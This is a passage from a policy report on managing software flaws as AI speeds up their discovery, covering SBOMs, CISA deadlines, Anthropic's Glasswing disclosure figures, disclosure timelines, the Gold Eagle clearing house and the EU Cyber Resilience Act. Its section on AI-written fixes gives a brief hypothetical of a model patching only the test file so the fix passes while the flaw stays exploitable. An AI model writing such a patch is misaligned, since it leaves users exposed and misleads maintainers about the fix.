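For about 40% of the cryptographic assets, it was unclear which team or supplier was responsible. Without an owner, nobody can approve downtime, organise tests or decide to undo a change that fails. Zelenovic and colleagues consider this the largest obstacle to migration. Dependence on suppliers was another obstacle, because many critical services got their cryptography from cloud platforms or payment libraries. The company could migrate those services only when the suppliers released updates, so it rearranged its plan around their schedules.

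The search also made the job look more manageable, because only 12 critical services, under 3% of the company's portfolio, held long-lived data that made early migration urgent.

The 40% was measured, but the claim about the largest obstacle is partly a prediction, because the study covers the search and not the migration. The study also covers only one anonymous company, and outsiders can't check the figures. Still, Ivezic saw something similar at two financial firms that had the money and the technical preparation but lost six months to committee discussions. Unclear ownership would do even more damage under a three-day repair deadline if finding out who was allowed to restart the server took two of those days.

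### The first day after an announcement

US civilian agencies keep a different list for vulnerabilities. CISA's Binding Operational Directive 23-01, from 2022, requires them to search their networks for machines every seven days and scan those machines for known flaws every 14 days. The results go automatically to a dashboard that CISA can also use. According to Sistany, agencies that can't report automatically must file a report by hand every two weeks.

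These scans identify machines and products but can miss the components inside a product. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of those components. It usually gives each component's name, version and supplier, and records which components contain others.

Suppose that at nine in the morning the developers of a widely used video-decoding library announce that every version before 4.7 lacks a length check, and release 4.7 to fix it. A hospital group runs 400 software products and has SBOMs for 300 of them. By half past nine its staff have searched those SBOMs and found that 20 products contain the library, 14 of them in a vulnerable version. The group's asset list places the 14 products on 600 machines, 30 of which are exposed to the internet.

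By noon the staff have blocked video uploads to the 30 machines and started checking the machines' logs for attacks. One of the 14 products is the group's own patient portal, so its programmers can switch to version 4.7 that afternoon. For the other 13, the group has to wait for each maker to release an update with the new library, but it can ask them on the first day when that update will be ready. It also has to contact the makers of the 100 products for which it has no SBOM.

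A second hospital group runs the same products without any SBOMs. The CVE record names the library but not the products that contain it. The group's scanners find the library when it is a separate file but miss it when the maker has merged it into a larger program. Staff email 400 suppliers, and by evening 60 have answered. Until the rest reply, the group can either block video on every exposed machine or leave some open to attack overnight.

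The SBOMs don't make the 13 suppliers work any faster, but they save the first group most of a day of searching. Federal agencies get only three days for the most urgent repairs.

An SBOM can also raise false alarms. One of the 14 products might include the library but never open a video from a stranger, and only the product's maker may know that. And if a maker updates its product every month but supplied an SBOM only at purchase, the hospital group will be searching an outdated list.

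Organisations can also use SBOMs to find cryptography. Vought advises agencies to analyse SBOMs with automated tools and add the results to a cryptographic bill of materials, a central record of the cryptography an agency uses. Zelenovic and colleagues recommend that buyers require a similar document from suppliers for every new purchase and major upgrade. A buyer that asks for this document and an SBOM in the same contract can prepare for both the post-quantum transition and the next flaw found in a software library.

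### Known weaknesses and undiscovered flaws

The day before the announcement, the first hospital group's SBOMs already listed the video library in the same 14 products. Nothing distinguished it from thousands of other components, because nobody at the hospital knew about the missing check. An SBOM helps its owner locate a flawed component only after someone else has discovered the flaw.

Everyone already knows that RSA has to be replaced, so an agency can count the RSA entries left in its cryptographic inventory. A hospital group with 10,000 software components can't measure its remaining work this way, because nobody knows how many of them contain undiscovered flaws.

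SBOMs can still help people decide where to search. A library used in 200 products, some of them on public servers, is a better target for an AI scan than one used in a single offline tool. A government could combine its agencies' SBOMs to choose which open-source projects to scan first. But the scan would still have to find the flaws, and a clean result would only mean that the model used had found none.

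Cryptographic inventories have the same limit when researchers find a weakness in a new algorithm. Young asked agencies to list only algorithms that a quantum computer could break, so a system that switches fully to ML-KEM drops off the list. If an improved version of Anthropic's lattice attack ever broke ML-KEM, an agency with only that list would have to search its systems again. Vought calls for a continuously updated inventory of all cryptographic assets, which would solve this problem. Agencies would then use it much like an SBOM, as a record of where each algorithm is used in case one turns out to be weak.

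### What a regulator can see

A regulator can use an organisation's inventories to check its decisions. Sistany argues that a regulator can govern a decision only as far as it can see the information behind that decision. If a software maker finds a flaw in its own product, rates it and ships the product anyway, people outside the company may never know. He finds that laws for software makers therefore require a report only after someone has exploited a flaw, or require a process for handling flaws without any check on what the maker decides about each one.

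For federal agencies, by contrast, Sistany reads Directive 26-04 as starting the repair period when CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue or when an agency finds it on a machine and updates its dashboard, whichever comes first. An agency's discovery of an unlisted flaw is therefore enough to start the period. He thinks CISA can enforce this only because Directive 23-01 had already made agencies report their scan results automatically. Scans are 14 days apart, so a three-day deadline can leave a flaw open for 17 days.

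Sistany himself raises the objection that starting the clock when an agency learns of a flaw discourages it from looking for flaws. Suppose an agency has 1,000 machines, of which 900 are on its asset list. It scans all 900, finds 450 flaws and repairs 360 of them on time, or 80%. If it had scanned only the 600 newest machines, it might have found 200 flaws and repaired 190 on time, or 95%. Its record would look better, although it would have repaired 170 fewer flaws on time and left 250 undiscovered on the other 300 machines.

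Sistany answers that automatic reporting exposes this trick, because CISA would see the number of scanned machines fall from 900 to 600 and could ask why. He also wants organisations to publish the scope of their scans next to the share of flaws they repair, because they can raise that share by scanning less.

This answer works for the 300 machines that the agency stopped scanning, but not for the 100 that were never on its list. Audits suggest that agencies do have such gaps. EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025) found that the US environmental agency lacked a complete and accurate inventory of its systems and software purchases, and so could not see all the assets on its network. TIGTA (2024), the inspector general for the US tax service, reported that the service needed to improve its inventories of systems, hardware and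 software, and to fix flaws on time. Both audits came out after Directive 23-01. CISA can catch some missing machines by comparing the dashboard with purchase records or with its own external scans, though these scans won't reveal internal machines.

Earlier directives fit Sistany's principle better than they fit his emphasis on automatic reporting. The 2019 directive already counted its deadlines from detection, but it covered only internet-facing systems, which CISA could scan itself. The 2021 directive could set deadlines for internal machines, a year before Directive 23-01, because those deadlines began when CISA added a flaw to its public catalogue. CISA therefore did not need to know what an agency had found. Automatic reporting is necessary mainly when a deadline starts from a discovery that only the agency would otherwise know about.

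It is also early to call the deadlines "enforceable", because nobody has enforced them yet. Directive 26-04 is still in its preparation period, so there is no record of how agencies perform under it. For now, automatic reporting has made the deadlines easier to check, but CISA still needs a way to make an agency act when it misses one.

Sistany predicts that if a government makes companies repair the flaws they find, and there is no independent record of those flaws, the companies will report fewer of them. If the number holds steady, his argument is wrong. An independent record could come from an auditor with access to a company's files, a certification scheme or a clause in a purchasing contract. He knows of no such arrangement between a software maker and any authority.

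### A list worth stealing

The records that let CISA check repairs would also help an attacker. A spy who steals a cryptographic inventory learns which traffic to record but can't decrypt it until a capable quantum computer exists, whereas someone who steals a list of unrepaired flaws can use it immediately. Sistany notes that companies typically keep such lists in the same tracking software as their other engineering work, with the same access rules, and he recommends tighter controls.

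For the federal cryptographic inventory, Young told agencies to submit only system identifiers, without names that would reveal what a system does or where it is. She also asked CISA and the National Security Agency to consider whether the inventory needed classification rules. An agency could protect its list of software flaws in a similar way, by using identifiers and separately storing the record of which system each one refers to. But repair staff would need quick access to both, so an attacker who took over one of their accounts might get both.

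An attacker can also learn from the public rules without stealing any list. Directive 26-04 lets agencies postpone some repairs on internal machines until the next major upgrade, and Sistany points out that anyone who reads it can infer where old flaws are likely to remain. SBOMs are less sensitive because an attacker can often get the product and take it apart to see what it contains.

Keeping no list would be worse, because an attacker with a capable AI model can search a network for flaws without one, while the people responsible for repairs would not know where to start. The safest way to make the list less valuable to attackers is to fix the flaws on it, which in many cases depends on how soon the software's maker supplies a fix.

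## Disclosure and the supply of fixes

In the post-quantum transition, NIST published one set of replacement algorithms for everyone, so a browser maker and a lock maker can both install ML-KEM. Each software flaw needs its own patch, because fixing a missing length check in a video library does nothing for a faulty comparison in an operating system. Somebody who knows the code has to write each patch, and for much of the world's shared software that person is a volunteer.

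### From candidate to fix

The most detailed public record of this work comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Each finding starts as a candidate, a crash or suspected flaw that the model reports. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that one of six outside security firms usually reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code. The maintainers then write and release a patch. One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine.

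Some maintainers ask for the raw findings, which then skip the outside review. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the May totals for reports and fixes to a security mailing list. The latest figures from Anthropic (2026) are from November:

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
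| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including raw findings | 1,596 in 281 projects | 5,087 in 680 projects |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report. By November, about 28,000 candidate flaws had reached neither a reviewer nor a maintainer. But maintainers also have a backlog, and adding reviewers would lengthen it by sending them more reports. While maintainers received about 3,500 more reports, they released about 530 more fixes, so the number of reported flaws without a known fix rose from roughly 1,500 to 4,500.

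These counts are rough. The "confirmed" count includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered its total of reported flaws in November after discovering that many duplicated its own earlier findings. The company may also miss fixes that maintainers release without announcing them.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) questioned the early figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, noting that almost none of the flaws had a patch and objecting that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. In May the company had given three reasons for the low number of patches: most of the 90-day disclosure period still lay ahead, some fixes were unannounced, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer holds, because by November all 1,596 of the early reports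 were more than five months old. Even if all 629 fixes were for those reports, about 60% of them would still be open. Unannounced fixes and duplicates may explain some of the gap, but overload probably explains much of it, since several maintainers had already told Anthropic that they lacked capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

Anthropic has since made its record easier to check. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding while the details are still secret. Once it releases the details, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the company has not changed them. The fingerprint does not prove that an undisclosed finding is real. In an outside check, VulnCheck found several fixes that predated Anthropic's report of the flaw, which suggests that others had found those flaws first. In one case, the security firm AISLE had supplied a fix for OpenSSL,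 a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported the problem.

The record covers only the open-source scans. By May, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had also found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, but Anthropic's update does not give the total number fixed. At first the partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic relaxed this rule in May, after lawmakers and others argued that it put smaller organisations at a disadvantage.

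### Who does the repairs, and who pays

Whether anyone fixes a flaw seems to depend heavily on how the report arrives. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes:

| Programme | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep, an AI system | 87 | 94% |
| Google's Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 93% |
| Anthropic, after outside review | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, which also reports in bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
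| Anthropic, sent without review | 3,216 | 5% |

The first two programmes sent a small number of carefully chosen reports. The others sent thousands, often to projects with few maintainers. The programmes also differ in the severity and age of their findings, so the table can't prove that volume caused the low rates. But the pattern predates the use of AI to find bugs. Syzbot, an automated system that tests the Linux kernel, reported 8,387 bugs between 2019 and 2023, and developers fixed 26% of them within 90 days.

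Companies that scan their own code avoid much of this delay. In three weeks this spring, customers of Anthropic's scanning product fixed more than 2,100 flaws using a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Their own engineers could make the changes, so they didn't have to persuade anyone outside the company. Google's Chrome team takes a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws from outside reports that credit an AI system, which is faster than its median for all outside reports.

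For open-source software, the finder pays for the search and, in Anthropic's case, for the outside review, while the maintainer usually writes the fix unpaid. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation that helps maintainers sort through reports. Anthropic also offers free scans, and gives eligible maintainers six months of free access to its models. This help saves some time but doesn't fund anyone's wages.

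Paying people to fix the open flaws may not cost much. If each of the roughly 4,500 flaws took two working days to fix, the work would take 9,000 days, or about 41 years of full-time work. At $150,000 a year, that would cost about $6 million. The estimate is crude, and new hires would need time to learn an unfamiliar codebase, but it suggests that governments could afford many more repairs than they now fund. Lbath and colleagues recommend that funders spend more on review and patches than on finding further flaws.

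### How well AI-written fixes hold up

AI can write patches too, but a patch is harder to check than an exploit. Running an exploit shows whether it works, while a correct patch has to remove the cause of the flaw without breaking anything else. Suppose a report on the video library comes with a file that crashes it. A model could write a patch that makes the library reject only that file. The patch would pass a test that uses the file, but an attacker could still exploit the flaw with any other file that has an overlong field.

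On a benchmark of real vulnerabilities that Lbath and colleagues cite, two OpenAI models fixed 81 to 84% of the flaws, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, fixed 80%. Maintainers of real projects accepted 69% of the patches from one programme. Linux kernel maintainers accepted every patch that another AI agent submitted for older versions of the kernel, but the agent was adapting fixes that people had already written for newer versions.

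A second model can check the first one's work. In another test, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reader on about 85% of fixes. Suppose a model writes 100 patches, of which 82 are correct, and the judge is right 85% of the time about good and bad patches alike. It would accept about 70 good patches and 3 bad ones, reducing the share of bad patches from 18% to about 4%, but it would also reject 12 good ones. The share of bad patches would be higher if the two models tend to make the same mistakes, as models with similar training might.

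A maintainer still has to read any patch that AI suggests. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to include a suggested patch where possible, label reports that came from AI, and try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. A good suggestion can reduce two days of work to an afternoon, but fixing is still the part of vulnerability research with the least independent evidence of how well AI performs.

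### How long to keep a flaw secret

The usual 90-day wait before a finder publishes a flaw gives the software's maker time to write a fix and a reason to hurry. The maker would lack that reason if the finder never published. Since 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that searches for zero-days in widely used products, has given makers 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 days to install the patch before publishing the details.

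In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that the team was dropping the extra 30 days. It now publishes details of a vulnerability 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. This period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Because the publication date no longer depends on when the fix is released, a maker that finishes early gives its users more time to install it. Under the 30-day rule, users will have 20 days to install a patch released on day 10, but only one day if it is released on day 29.

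The extra 30 days made sense when attackers needed weeks to work out a flaw from its patch. AI can now do this so quickly that Silvanovich treats the delay between patch and exploit as zero, which she calls a reasonable but imperfect assumption. She worries that holding back the details makes users wrongly believe the flaw is secret. Lbath and colleagues cite a demonstration in which GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six versions of Firefox from information that was public when each version came out.

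Anthropic shortened its disclosure periods three days after Project Zero did. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports sent in January 2027. Anthropic's main reason is that different finders now discover the same flaws more often.

Anthropic's policy differs from Project Zero's on two points. Anthropic will still usually wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. That wait does little against an attacker with a good model, though it may slow down one who would copy a published exploit. Anthropic also gives makers less time to fix severe flaws, which is reasonable because those flaws do more damage if an attacker finds them. Project Zero has one deadline for everything it reports, because severity doesn't affect how likely an attacker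 is to find a flaw.

Makers gave Project Zero several arguments against moving faster. Publishing a flaw before a fix exists gives attackers something they can still exploit. Makers may fix the flaws with the tightest deadlines first, even when others are more dangerous. Some may decide they can't meet a 30-day deadline and stop trying. Project Zero is cutting the period in stages partly for these reasons.

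Whether a shorter deadline reduces risk depends partly on how many makers would meet it. Suppose 100 makers each take 80 days to fix a flaw under a 90-day rule. Under a 30-day rule, 70 of them finish in 30 days, while the other 30 still take 80. In total, the shorter deadline removes 5,000 days on which a flaw is secret and unfixed, and adds 1,500 days on which a flaw is public and unfixed. It reduces the total risk only if a public day is less than 3.3 times as dangerous as a secret one. That threshold rises to 20 times if 95 makers finish in time, and falls to 1.3 times if only 25 do.

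At the old rediscovery rate of about 5.7% a year, a public flaw was surely far more than 20 times as dangerous as a secret one. AI has narrowed the difference by an unknown amount. On these numbers, short deadlines suit large companies that can meet them, but are hard to justify for a volunteer with 50 reports waiting. Publishing also lets users disconnect the machine or block the attack, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

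Both policies allow exceptions. Project Zero has made them for hardware flaws. Anthropic will negotiate over flaws in critical infrastructure and shared technical standards, and may allow 14 more days if a maintainer is making progress. If attackers are already using a flaw, Anthropic aims to publish within seven days. A deadline is effective only if the finder keeps to it. Anthropic acknowledged in November that it had not published some serious flaws whose 90 days had run out, and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

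Linux maintainers have gone further than either company and now ask people to treat any bug found with an AI model as already public, which effectively reduces the disclosure period to zero.

### The catalogue of known flaws

Most organisations learn about a fix through its CVE record. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to check each record, the records published in January 2026 would have taken about six full-time analysts to check, and those published in October about 24.

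NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and product names to CVE records so that scanning software can match them to the machines on a network. NIST had already fallen far behind on this work in 2024. In April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every record and began to prioritise flaws listed in CISA's KEV catalogue, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that it classes as critical. For other flaws, users depend more on what the software's maker writes in its own CVE record.

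The CVE catalogue has also had funding problems. Its operator, the non-profit MITRE, nearly lost its government funding in 2025. The programme got a protected budget line in January 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. A proposed amendment to the annual US defence bill would place the programme in CISA by law, create a 15-member board, require CISA and NIST to write a joint modernisation plan, and make the extra analysis part of the programme's formal mission. The EU's cyber agency has appointed another body to issue CVE identifiers, as the July issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported. This spreads the work of numbering flaws but does not add anyone to analyse them.

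CISA is also losing experience. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws, was about to leave.

Some fixes never reach the CVE catalogue. Anthropic's findings had led to only 230 CVE records by November, along with 503 advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, and some maintainers had released fixes with neither. Federal repair deadlines apply to flaws that have a CVE. A hospital can't search its component lists for a flaw that nobody has announced, but an attacker who watches the project's code can still see the fix.

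### Hathaway's proposals

Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cyber adviser, thinks the problem is too large for private arrangements between those who find flaws and those who make the software. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of her article, which calls on governments, software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency-response organisations to work together, nationally and internationally, to repair flaws faster, coordinate patching on a large scale and invest steadily in automated repair. She blames the industry for putting speed ahead of secure design for decades, and discusses the conflict between a government's wish to defend systems and its wish to break into them.

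Two readers of Schneier's blog raised useful objections. Clive Robinson argued that dealing with the cause of bad code would be more productive than repeatedly repairing its effects. Another reader noted that Hathaway allows 12 to 24 months to fix flaws before malicious users of AI find them, without explaining the figure. That period already looks too long, given how soon GLM 5.3 followed Mythos Preview. But Glasswing's record supports her call for investment in repair.

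### Gold Eagle

The day after Schneier's post, President Trump signed an order that covers part of what Hathaway asked for. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearing house with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the national cyber director. The clearing house is meant to keep teams from duplicating scans, find and validate flaws, decide which to fix first, and coordinate the distribution of patches. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

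The government announced the clearing house, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes how officials expect it to work. Participants will submit flaws through a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build. Engineers from government and industry will check that each flaw is real, rank it and work on a fix. A shared hub will then pass the information to those who need it. The clearing house will also use models such as Mythos to search for flaws itself.

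At launch, Gold Eagle was taking in and validating flaws, but officials were still building a way to distribute them without leaks. The White House (2026) said that open-source groups and critical infrastructure companies were taking part, alongside the Treasury, the Pentagon and CISA. It promised coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before" but did not say how many flaws Gold Eagle had received or helped to fix.

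A month later, Geller (2026) interviewed experts for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*. They thought such promises were overblown but expected the programme to help organisations decide what to patch first. The programme could also save maintainers from reading several reports of the same flaw. At least four teams found October's PHP flaws, and Anthropic's own findings overlapped so much that it had to correct its totals.

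Gold Eagle's effect on the supply of fixes will depend on how many engineers it has. The White House describes it as using existing authorities and resources. The order tells the budget office to look for grant money, but that money is for applicants who develop AI that detects vulnerabilities. One company's programme alone has 4,500 reported flaws waiting for a fix, so money for detection will mostly add to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

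Companies may also hesitate to submit what they find. GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* concludes that success depends on whether industry trusts the system enough. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) cites a lawyer who warns that a bank that reports flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. If criminals later broke in through a reported flaw, the report would be evidence that the bank had known about it. A bank might also reasonably ask who else will read its submission, because the Treasury contains the office that supervises national banks.

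Officials answered part of this concern by pointing to a 2015 law that protects companies that share cyber threat information with the government. The law was due to expire in September 2026, and one official told reporters that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

The government could also use the flaws before anyone fixes them. The NSA defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and the order gives it a role in the clearing house. A collection of validated, unfixed flaws in widely used software would be valuable to the NSA's hackers and to any foreign spy who stole it. The US government already has a process for deciding whether to disclose the flaws its agencies find or keep them for its own use, but the order doesn't mention that process or forbid participating agencies from exploiting the flaws they receive.

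The danger that officials will keep reported flaws secret and exploit them is probably limited, for two reasons. The order directs the clearing house to get flaws fixed, and a company that submits one can also tell the maker directly, so officials can't keep it secret by themselves. AI also makes hoarding flaws less useful, because someone else may find and report the same flaw within weeks. But an intelligence agency could still use a flaw before it is fixed, since it may need only a few days and flaws wait much longer than that in the repair queues.

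Gold Eagle could reassure its participants by adopting practices from Anthropic's ledger. It could publish a dated fingerprint of each flaw when it receives the report, tell the software's maker within a fixed number of days, and release the details after the flaw is fixed. Outsiders could then work out how long the government had held each flaw, and whether it had told the maker on time.

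## Legal duties on software makers

A software maker that ignores a disclosure deadline set by Google or Anthropic may see its flaw published but breaks no law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes legal duties in two stages. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are using. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to handle and fix flaws that nobody has attacked yet.

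The Act covers hardware and software on the EU market that can connect to a device or network. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines a maker as anyone who markets such a product under their own name, even free of charge. Cars, aircraft and medical devices have separate rules, and the Act exempts products built only for defence or national security.

### Reporting an attack

Once a maker becomes aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The early warning need only indicate a reportable event and name the member states where the product is available, according to *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The notification describes the flaw and the attack in general terms, and what users can do about them. A final report is due within 14 days of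 a fix or mitigation becoming available.

Makers file all of this on one platform, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, each notification goes to the incident-response team in the country where the maker has its main establishment and, except in unusual cases, to ENISA at the same time. The national team passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, but can delay this if sharing would create a security risk. Makers must also inform affected users, but don't have to announce the flaw publicly.

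The Act counts a flaw as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in someone's system without permission. CISA also counts failed attempts, so a flaw can have a three-day repair deadline in the US before its maker must report it under the Act.

Open-source foundations have lighter duties. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says that "stewards", organisations that support open-source products without being their makers, must report to the extent that they take part in development. This duty does not apply yet, and authorities can't fine stewards for any breach of the Act.

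The platform opened on schedule, according to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, but accepts only mandatory notifications. ENISA has postponed voluntary reporting without giving a date, so a maker that wants to warn authorities about a dangerous flaw before anyone exploits it has to contact them another way. A maker can file up to 20 notifications before its national team has validated its account. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page lists an upgrade on 20 October but not the number of notifications, and there appears to be no public figure elsewhere. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many makers have reported an attack or how many reported late.

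Enforcement is also weak for now. The Act's explanation of its start dates gives earlier dates for the reporting duties and the rules on product-testing bodies, but not for the fines, so authorities probably can't impose them before December 2027. Even then, they can't fine a small company for missing the 24-hour deadline.

### The Commission leaves the Act alone

The European Commission has not proposed changing these duties in response to AI. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, describes existing EU law as "robust to technological and threat developments" if governments implement it effectively. The law firm REVERA confirms in *European Commission Presents Cybersecurity and AI Action Plan* that the plan creates no new obligations.

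The plan does require ENISA to prepare the reporting platform and the EU's vulnerability database for the speed at which AI finds flaws, and to run a pilot scheme in which sponsors lend staff or AI tools to open-source maintainers. The Commission also plans a competition to develop AI that helps fix flaws, and wants EU-wide guidance on which to fix first. A separate proposal from January, which predates Mythos Preview, would have ENISA build a common EU service for managing vulnerabilities, according to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* summary.

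Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, concludes that Brussels can offer little beyond recommendations and negotiations for access to American models. This fairly describes the plan's legal force, but the Act's main duties have not started, and reopening the law now could have delayed them.

### Five hundred flaws before a release

Suppose a company that makes accounting software scans its code with an AI model four weeks before a release and confirms 500 flaws. Its engineers judge that attackers could realistically use 120 of them. The other 380 seem impractical to exploit, for example because an attacker would already need full control of the computer. The team can fix 25 flaws a week, or 100 before the release.

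If the release is in February 2027, the Act doesn't require the company to report or fix any of the 500. The company fixes 100 and ships with the other 400. At 9 a.m. on 10 March, it learns that a criminal has used one of those 400 to break into a customer's computer. The early warning is due by 9 a.m. on 11 March and the notification by 9 a.m. on 13 March. If the company releases a patch on 20 March and offered no earlier workaround, its final report is due by 3 April. These reporting rules set no deadline for the patch, so if the company takes six months to produce any remedy, the final report isn't due until after that.

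If the release is in February 2028, the company has to fix all 120 usable flaws first. Springlex's *Annex I Essential cybersecurity requirements* reproduces the rule that, on the basis of the maker's risk assessment, a product must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". At 25 fixes a week, this takes almost five weeks, so the release slips by about a week unless the company removes the affected features or finds more engineers.

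The other 380 have no fixed deadline. According to *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (Simon, Silverstein and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, makers must fix the flaws they discover "without delay". Under the Act, how urgently they must do so depends on the risk.

| | Release in February 2027 | Release in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 flaws that attackers could use | No duty to fix | Fix before release |
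| 380 other flaws | No duty to fix | Document, and fix without delay in proportion to the risk |
| Flaws in other people's components | No duty to tell anyone | Tell the component's maintainer, fix the flaw, and share any fix the company has written |
| Reporting the 500 to authorities | None | None, but an authority can ask for documents |
| A flaw that attackers use after release | Reports at 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days after a remedy | The same |

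The rule on components could greatly help open-source maintainers. If 90 of the 500 flaws are in open-source libraries, the company can't quietly fix its own copies and leave everyone else exposed. A maintainer who receives a working fix with the report has much less left to do.

The company must provide this support for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and must tell buyers the end date when they purchase the product. It may fix only the latest version, provided customers can upgrade to it for free and without paying to change the rest of their equipment.

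Many of the 500 flaws are probably also in the version that customers already run. If that version went on the market before 11 December 2027, the duties to fix flaws apply to it only if the company substantially modifies it after that date. The new release may make the old version more dangerous to use, because attackers can compare the two to find the flaws that the company fixed.

The boundary between the 120 and the 380 will also move. The Act defines an exploitable flaw as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions", and what is practical depends on the adversary's tools. Sistany describes the same problem in Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products. Its evaluators can certify a product with known flaws if an attack would take too much time and expertise. They reopen the judgement when the product changes or the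 certificate expires, but not when attacks become easier. If the accounting company classifies a flaw as impractical to exploit because an expert would need three months, and a new model can later do it in an afternoon, the classification becomes wrong even though the code has not changed.

### What should start the clock

Sistany objects to the reporting duty because it depends on what attackers do. The accounting company knew about 400 flaws in February and told nobody outside the company. It first had to report in March, after a criminal had found one of them and a customer had suffered. He notes that EU rules on data breaches and on disruptions to essential services also apply only after harm that outsiders can see.

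He concedes that the Act's duties from December 2027 start earlier, but calls them process obligations, which require makers to follow a procedure without requiring them to fix any particular flaw before any particular release. That understates them, because the Act also sets a condition on the product itself, which must not have exploitable flaws known to the maker on the day of release. His criticism about visibility still holds, because the maker decides which flaws count as exploitable, and an authority sees that decision only if it asks for the documents.

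A compliance specialist gave Sistany the best argument for the existing trigger, which is that a sensible maker will fix known flaws early to avoid ever having to send a 24-hour warning about them. The duty to report attacks would then prompt repairs long before any attack.

Sistany accepts that this incentive exists but argues that it mainly changes the order in which makers fix flaws. The number of engineers and the release date determine how many flaws get fixed, and AI finds more flaws without adding engineers. A maker trying to avoid reports will also start with the flaws that outsiders are most likely to find. Those tend to be shallow, so a serious design mistake may wait. If AI makes outsiders likely to find the deep flaws too, the order improves, but the maker has to fix everything at once with the same staff.

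His evidence comes from organisations that install patches, because makers publish no comparable figures. The security firm Qualys found that the number of KEV flaws on its customers' machines, counted once per machine, rose by 78% in a year, from about 296 million to 527 million. For the flaws that teams closed, the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days, but they closed a smaller share of the total.

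A maker's capacity is less fixed than his answer implies. Suppose a repair costs the accounting company €1,500 and an attack would cost it €200,000 in emergency work and lost customers. Fixing a flaw pays if the chance of an attack on it is above 0.75%. If AI raises that chance from 0.5% to 2%, the expected loss from each unfixed flaw rises from €1,000 to €4,000. Repairing all 400 flaws would cost €600,000 and avoid an expected loss of €1.6 million, so the company should hire more engineers. They would not arrive in time for a release four weeks away, but they could help with the next one.

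AI that writes patches could also add capacity, but Sistany doubts it will add much, because most of the cost comes from testing, adapting the fix to older versions and getting customers to upgrade. He says he has no published cost breakdown to prove this.

The specialist's argument is weak for a different reason. Reporting costs the maker little, because the report goes to public authorities in confidence and a small company faces no fine if its early warning is late. Most of the €200,000 in the example comes from the attack itself, which the company would want to avoid even without a reporting law.

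The EU could instead require makers to report every serious flaw they know about. This would give ENISA a collection of unrepaired flaws at least as tempting to spies as Gold Eagle's, and it would reward companies that don't look for flaws. The 2027 rule already partly rewards not looking, since a maker that never scans its code has no "known" flaws to fix. The Act limits this by requiring regular security tests, but it doesn't require them to use AI. Technical standards, and how strictly authorities read them, will determine whether a maker can comply using last decade's tools.

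A less dangerous option is to report numbers without details. Sistany wants each maker to calculate, for every release, the share of confirmed flaws that it has fixed:

coverage = flaws fixed ÷ flaws identified.

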